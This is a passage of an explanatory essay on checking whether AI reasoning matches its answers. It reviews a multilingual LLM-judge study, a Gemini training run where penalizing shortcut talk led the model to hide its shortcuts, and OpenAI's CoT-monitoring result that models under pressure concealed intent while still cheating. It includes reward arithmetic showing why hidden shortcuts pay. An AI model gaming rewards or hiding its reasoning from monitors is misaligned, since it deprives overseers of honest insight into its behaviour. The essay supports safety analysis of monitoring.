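4. A language model reads the question, the options and the remaining reasoning, and picks the answer that the reasoning supports.

If the judge's choice differs from the model's answer, the response counts as inconsistent. The judge could also mark the reasoning as inconclusive. Ovalle and colleagues applied this to about 66,000 responses, keeping only those with a valid letter from A to D, which may mean that they dropped the inconclusive ones. Here are their results, averaged over the six models:

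| Language | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent, all answers (%) | Inconsistent, right answers (%) | Inconsistent, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Ukrainian | 82.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 79.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Hindi | 78.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Korean | 79.6 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 22.5 |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasize that the rate is about twice as high in languages that don't use the Latin script, but Korean accounts for a good deal of the difference. Ukrainian, which uses the Cyrillic script, has a rate close to that of Spanish. Among right answers, every language except Korean has a rate between 1.3% and 1.9%. Something specific to Korean, such as poor translation, might explain that pattern just as well as script does. The translation check that the researchers describe in detail covered only 30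 Spanish responses, two of which had errors.

The judge may also account for part of the difference between right and wrong answers. It is given the question and may be able to answer it without the reasoning. It could then pick the correct option even when the reasoning supports a wrong one, which would make the response look inconsistent.

In one published example, the judge seems to have failed to follow the reasoning. The question asks where population growth has been greatest. The model rejects option A, which says that Africa has the lowest economic growth, and concludes that the answer is D, which says that Africa's growth is steady. The judge picked A. It chose the same answer as human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 cases, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. Inconsistency rates of a few percent are hard to trust with a judge like that, though comparisons between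 models are probably safer.

In one such comparison, longer reasoning went with fewer inconsistent responses. Qwen3-32B was inconsistent in 0.9% of English responses with its reasoning mode on and 2.2% with it off. In Korean, the rates were 8.5% and 9.8%, a smaller relative improvement.

The judge also labeled faults in the reasoning, using categories that people had developed from examples. The most common were ambiguous facts (24%), unsupported claims (23%) and illogical leaps (18%). The first two are mostly problems with the evidence and needn't make an answer incoherent. In the population example, the judge faulted the model for giving no data on Africa's population growth, but the model's choice of D follows from what it wrote. A better example of incoherence is a Korean response in which the model suggested either 40% or 55% and wrote that more data was needed, so its reasoning hadn't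 settled which option to choose.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

If a text-based check finds a fault, developers may be tempted to train the model to pass the check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, to stop it from gaming its tasks, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

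Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

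Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because features of a solution aren't a direct count of shortcuts. A developer who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

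The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut in its text can train it to hide the shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 0.9, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.4, which is less than an honest attempt earns, as the developer intended. But a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 0.9, so training favors that over both an honest attempt and an open shortcut.

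In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning during coding tasks. This could catch far more cheating than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the training reward helped when the training pressure was light. Under more pressure, models learned to hide their intent and kept misbehaving, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* as a reason never to train on reasoning text this way.

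A coherence check could fail for the same reason. If a model has already settled on an output of 22 for the even-number function, it can pass the check by writing a total of 11. In the triangle problem, a model is rewarded for answering 48 because the label is faulty. If coherence were rewarded too, a false derivation of 48 would earn the highest reward, and the contradiction that exposed the problem would disappear.

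For code, a developer can reduce this risk by also rewarding correct intermediate states, as StepCodeReasoner does. No interpreter can supply the true reasons for recommending an exception to the refund policy, so a coherence check on that kind of answer is more trustworthy if developers use it only to measure the model and keep it out of the training reward. Dragan and Popa cite the Gemini run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.
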